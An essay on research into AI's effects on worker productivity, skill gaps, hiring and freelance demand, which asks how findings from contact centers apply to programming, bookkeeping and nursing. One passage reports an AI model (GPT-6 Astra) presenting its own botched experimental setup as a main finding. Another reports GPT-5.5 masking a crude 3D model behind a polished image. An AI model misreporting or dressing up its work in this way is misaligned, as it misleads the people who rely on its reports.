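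The largest early evidence on programmers comes from three field experiments by Zheyuan Cui and colleagues. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly chosen programmers an AI assistant that suggests the next lines of code. Across 4,867 programmers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, list the results of these three experiments and the software company's 15% gain as well-established gains on individual tasks.

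One careful trial found instead that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial from February to June 2025. It had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers resembled the best support workers at the software company, who also gained nothing because they already knew most of what the assistant could tell them.

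METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. In every case in the table, a person did the work with AI's help, though some programmers in the last trial also ran AI agents.

| Experiment | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
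| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | 12% more tasks, 25% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 programmers | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, late 2025, returning | 10 programmers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, late 2025, new | 47 programmers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

METR calls its newer results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. For example, if AI shortens 70 of a programmer's 100 equally long tasks by 5% and the other 30 by half, the average saving is 18.5%. If the programmer withholds those 30 tasks, the experiment will measure 5%.

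The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's suspicion, but the difference is modest, so the withheld tasks could hide a very large speed-up only if they were quite unlike the submitted ones.

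### When experienced workers gain more

The early experiments, like the contact-center studies, showed skill compression. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers. At Boston Consulting Group, quality scores rose by 43% among consultants who had scored below average on a first test and by 17% among the rest. Both figures are gains over the consultants' own first scores, so luck on that test probably exaggerates the difference, as it did on Taobao. In the three programming experiments, newer staff used the assistant more and gained more.

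Later studies found cases where the stronger workers gained most. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated how much of the code that programmers share on GitHub came from AI. Beginners relied on AI more, but only experienced programmers produced more as a result. In the telemarketing experiment, a chatbot also helped skilled sales workers more than less skilled ones.

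A support worker can often send a good AI suggestion unchanged. A shop owner has to decide whether "advertise more" is good advice for that shop, and a programmer has to notice when generated code will fail under heavy traffic. AI moves the work from producing to checking, so its effect on the skill gap depends on which of the two requires more skill.

Suppose an expert writes a piece of code in 60 minutes and a beginner in 90, so the expert is 1.5 times as productive. With AI, both only need to check a draft, which takes the expert 15 minutes and the beginner 45. Both are faster, but the expert is now three times as productive. If checking took them 15 and 20 minutes instead, the expert would be only 1.33 times as productive. AI should therefore narrow the gap between experts and beginners most where anyone can recognize a good answer, as in much of customer service.

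Freelance platforms offer another way to look for compression, because clients should give less weight to skill if AI has narrowed the differences between workers. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's launch, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired in the job categories most exposed to language models. Hourly rates became more useful, and demand shifted toward cheaper freelancers.

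This is consistent with skill compression, but it measures what clients look at, not how well freelancers work. Clients also have reason to trust profiles less now that anyone can have ChatGPT write a polished one, even if the skill gap between freelancers hasn't narrowed. Client ratings are harder to change with AI, so separate results for ratings would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Polished work and correct work

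Taobao's assistant raised customer ratings without reducing repeat contacts. The clearest parallel outside customer service is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents working alone on freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, such as 3D models, animated advertisements and floor plans. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each. Human evaluators count the share of AI results that are at least as good as the professional's.

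Human grading is expensive, so the index's developers built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those from human graders. They then used it to grade two newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results.

| Model | Share accepted by human evaluators | Share accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
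| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models correctly but overstated the newer ones' performance by 2.3 to 2.9 times, largely because it could not reliably open project files in the professional software needed to check them. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have rated the work highly. Similarly, a customer may rate a support worker highly for politely explaining a refund, then never receive it.

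A company that uses AI to grade its AI agents could make the same mistake. If it adjusts the grader on an old model and then installs a better model, its reported success rate may triple while the true rate rises much less. Contact centers can check the grades against repeat contacts within days, but an architect's client may not discover a wrong measurement until construction starts.

Research has the same problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented those failures as a main finding about the models. To notice the error, a reader would have needed to examine the set-up as well as the write-up.

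### Company output and hiring

A gain on one task becomes much smaller when spread over a whole job. If a programmer spends 40% of the day writing code and an assistant raises coding output by 26%, the same code takes 21% less time, which saves about 8% of the day. If the programmer uses all the saved time for more work, total output rises by only about 9%. Support workers spend most of their paid time on the contacts that an assistant speeds up, so more of the gain reaches the company.

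Rice and Guerrini looked for such gains in the accounts of 13,331 listed companies around the world. They searched the transcripts of 340,361 calls with investors, using a language model to find statements that a company was using AI, and counted a company as an adopter once such statements had appeared in two consecutive quarters. The model agreed with a human reader on 87% of 500 test sentences. Rice and Guerrini then paired 1,296 adopters with companies of similar size, growth and profitability in the same sector that had never reported using AI.

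Before ChatGPT's launch, adopters' revenue per employee grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than matched companies', while employment growth did not differ clearly. Since then, Rice and Guerrini find that adopters' employment has grown 0.7 points a year more slowly and their revenue per employee about 1.6 points a year faster, though the revenue result is only marginally significant. They interpret the change as the first sign of AI replacing labor, but the difference in employment is small, about 2% fewer jobs over three years. A company that plans to hire less also has reason to tell investors about AI, so some of the slower hiring may be a cause of those statements rather than an effect of AI.

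Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, measured AI adoption by companies' payments rather than their statements. They linked records from Ramp, a company that processes business spending, to Revelio Labs' workforce data for 21,559 American companies. A company counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee increased their headcount by 10.2% over the following two years, compared with similar companies that had not yet adopted AI. Their entry-level headcount rose by 12%, and customer service was among the roles that grew. Headcount at the other two thirds showed no clear change.

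Adopters were already larger and faster-growing than other companies, so the economists compared them only with later adopters. This comparison doesn't rule out the effects of other changes that happened when a company began to buy AI. For example, a company that has just raised money may buy software and hire people in the same months. The study also divides AI spending by headcount before adoption, so a company that buys licenses for people it is about to hire will look like a heavy user. The gains were concentrated in the information sector, which includes software companies, many of which were expanding because of demand for AI.

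The Danish study found no difference between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not, so of the three studies, one shows faster hiring, one slower hiring and one no change. Each compares companies that chose to use AI with companies that did not, or had not yet. Together they give little support to the idea that first buying AI leads a company to cut staff. None can measure jobs lost when a company that uses AI takes customers from one that doesn't.

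### Spending on freelancers and on AI

Companies can stop using freelancers without dismissing anyone, so replacement should appear first in freelance work. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's records from 2021 to 2025 to follow companies that had paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in both the first and second quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

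Stevens then grouped the companies by how much of their spending had gone to freelancers just before ChatGPT's launch, and compared how each group's spending changed. By the third quarter of 2025, the group that had relied most on freelancers had cut freelancers' share of its spending by 15 percentage points relative to the group that had relied on them least. The most reliant group had raised AI's share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that for every dollar companies in that group stopped paying freelancers, they paid 3 cents more for AI. The next most reliant group paid 30 cents more.

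Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents per dollar, not 3. Stevens' claim that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper also fits 4 or 5 cents, since 3 cents would make it 33 times cheaper. More importantly, the figures exclude AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the wages of employees who now use AI to do the freelancers' work. Some of the work that companies stopped paying freelancers for may also have gone undone. Payment records don't show whether AI did a task alone or helped an employee.

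The companies might also have spent less on freelancers even without AI. Businesses hire a freelancer for a logo or a website and stop when the work is finished. Stevens chose companies that were buying such work in early 2022 and ranked them by how much they bought in one quarter, so the top group's spending was likely to fall furthest anyway. That group had spent even more in late 2021, before ChatGPT, which Stevens acknowledges as a possible flaw. AI probably did replace some freelance work, but the 15-point figure likely overstates how much.

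Siddiq and Zhang found a much smaller change on Upwork itself, where demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%, SmarterArticles reports. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours than other projects. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work. Their finding can be true while total demand falls, because the clients who still hire may be those with harder projects. Contact centers show the same pattern when an AI agent takes the short contacts.

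Employers also seem most willing to do without a beginner when the work is simple. In the survey experiment *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), companies read about a need for extra capacity on tasks of either high or low complexity, assigned at random. They then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. The paper concludes that complexity lowers the risk of replacement. The answers describe intentions, and chance left the groups slightly unequal, with companies of at least 100 employees making up 33% of one and 28% of the other. Still, the result fits the view that AI agents compete most directly with new support workers.

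### Features that help a result carry over

Seven features of contact centers affect whether findings there apply to another job. They matter for different findings, so a job that lacks one may still resemble a contact center in other ways.

A vendor can train an assistant on recorded examples of the best performers' work. Newer models have learned a lot from public text, so a company's own records now matter most for knowledge found nowhere else, such as how its products fail. Quick, cheap checks on outcomes show managers whether a tool works and let engineers improve it. Nubank could test ten versions of its card-delivery agent because customers' responses arrived within days.

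Whether AI can act alone depends on the cost of an error and how easily it can hand work to a person. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation rule, acting is cheaper than handing over when the chance of being right exceeds 1 − (cost of handover ÷ cost of error). The costs below are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

- A bookkeeper can check an entry for $2, and correcting a wrong one at the end of the month costs $20. AI should post the entry itself if it is at least 90% likely to be right.
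- A programmer can review a change for $50, and a fault that reaches customers costs $1,000. The threshold is 95%.
- A nurse can check a dose for $5, and a wrong dose costs $500,000. The threshold is 99.999%, or one error in 100,000 doses.

The other three features affect jobs more than performance. If a company can move work abroad, AI may change where people do it as well as how many do it. High turnover lets an employer shrink quickly without layoffs, while a team that loses 15% of its members a year would take more than four years to halve this way. Licensing laws can require a qualified person to remain responsible even when software could do the task.

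*AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the conditions that decide how far companies replace labor with AI: AI's cost relative to wages, the quality of its output, regulation, customers' preferences and how routine the work is. Of these, customers' preferences are the main one missing from the seven features. Many patients will care whether a person sits with them after an operation, even though a customer may not care whether a person traces a parcel.

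### Programming, bookkeeping and nursing

The table applies the seven features to three jobs. The entries are predictions from the features, not results of studies.

| Feature | Programming | Bookkeeping | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded examples of good work | Plentiful, so beginners write better code | Plentiful in past accounts, so beginners make fewer mistakes | Charts record treatment but little bedside skill, so skill gaps narrow mainly in paperwork |
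| Quick, cheap checks | Tests catch many faults but not poor design, so gains are clearest on small tasks | Accounts must balance, so AI improves fast, though entries in the wrong category go unnoticed | Recovery takes days and has many causes, so managers struggle to measure gains |
| Low cost of an error | Varies, so AI works alone on internal tools before payment systems | Low for entries and high for tax filings, so AI works alone on entries first | Very high for treatment, so AI advises and a nurse decides |
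| Easy handover | Hard for large changes, so reviewing uses up part of the saving | Easy, because an odd entry stands alone, so a few people can oversee many accounts | Hard at the bedside, so AI agents stay with scheduling and notes |
| Movable work | Yes, so some countries gain jobs while others lose them | Yes, with the same result | No, so jobs stay near patients |
| High turnover | Usually lower than in contact centers, so teams shrink more slowly or through layoffs | Usually lower, with the same result | Many hospitals already have vacancies, so saved time fills gaps before it cuts jobs |
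| No licensing | Usually none, so no law slows replacement | None for basic bookkeeping, so the law protects only some filings | Licensed, so a nurse stays responsible |

Bookkeeping is the closest match to customer service, especially in small companies with simple accounts. Judging by contact centers, software will probably take over routine entries, the remaining entries will take longer on average, and young people looking for a first job will notice the change before current staff do. The number of entries posted automatically would be as misleading a measure as containment, because the easy entries never took much time.

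Programming differs from customer support most in the handover. A support worker who takes over a chat can read it in a minute, while a programmer who takes over a large change has to understand code that somebody else wrote. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. At a setting that costs slightly less, an attempt by Fable averaged $6.72, far less than an hour of a programmer's time. At that price, companies will have AI attempt almost everything, and they will be short of people who can tell which attempts are good. This favors experienced programmers, so the contact-center result on skill compression is a poor guide to programming.

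Nursing shares few features with contact center work, and most of the job takes place away from a screen. The findings carry over only to its office work, such as writing notes, where an AI assistant can save time as it did for support workers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick calls the newest models almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

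### Old evidence and much better models

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that the evidence is old. The software company's assistant ran on GPT-3, and most of the experiments in other occupations used models from 2022 to 2025. Those models helped with parts of a task, while current ones finish whole projects, so a 15% gain from suggested replies may be of little use in predicting their effects.

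On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent matched the professional's work on 2.5% of projects when the index was released in late 2025, and on 15.8% by July 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision in the model Anthropic released that November.

A rise of this kind can suddenly change a company's decision. The index's average project is worth $600. If an AI attempt costs $50, checking the result costs another $50, and the client pays a professional the full $600 when the attempt fails, trying AI first is worthwhile when the success rate exceeds 100 ÷ 600, or 16.7%.

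| Success rate | Expected cost of trying AI first | Compared with hiring a professional |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $685 | 14% more |
| 15.8% | $605 | 1% more |
| 30% (hypothetical) | $520 | 13% less |

A client who tested AI in July and rejected it would have been right, but wrong if the success rate had been one point higher. The break-even success rate depends on the assumed costs, and would be 33% at $150 an attempt, the most that the Center for AI Safety allowed for Fable 5. A company can't decide what to do in late 2026 from a 2023 figure for speed or success. METR's finding of a 19% slowdown was already doubtful within a year.

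The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on projects did not fall as the time a professional needed to complete them rose. AI could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but it finished in minutes other jobs that would take a person hours. Employers therefore can't simply give AI the short projects and people the long ones, as many contact centers do with contacts.

Findings about how companies organize work may hold for longer, because they do not depend on how good the model is. A better model on Taobao would still have been limited to the same fixed remedies. Automating the shortest contacts would still reduce total work by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of contacts. Customers who became upset would still get little help if a person stepped in late and earned nothing extra for the effort.

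Tests of the newest models suggest that such findings still matter. In October 2026, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its own employees' work, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Hong and colleagues point out that meeting 65% of a task's requirements still means failing the task, because a person has to find and fix the rest. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the employee standard. People therefore still have to check AI's work and take over from it, and when they take over still matters.

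The Remote Labor Index may also make whole jobs look easier to automate than they are. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that its projects are too self-contained for a high score to imply that a profession can be automated. Freelancers on the index receive a finished brief and accompanying files, whereas employees often have to work out what the client wants, as support workers at the software company did for much of their 40-minute chats.

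Findings about handovers apply only while there is someone to hand over to. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. For such tasks, it no longer matters much whether AI helps beginners more than experts, or how employers should pay the person who steps in. Contact-center studies of AI assistants will lose relevance fastest in jobs made up mostly of these tasks.
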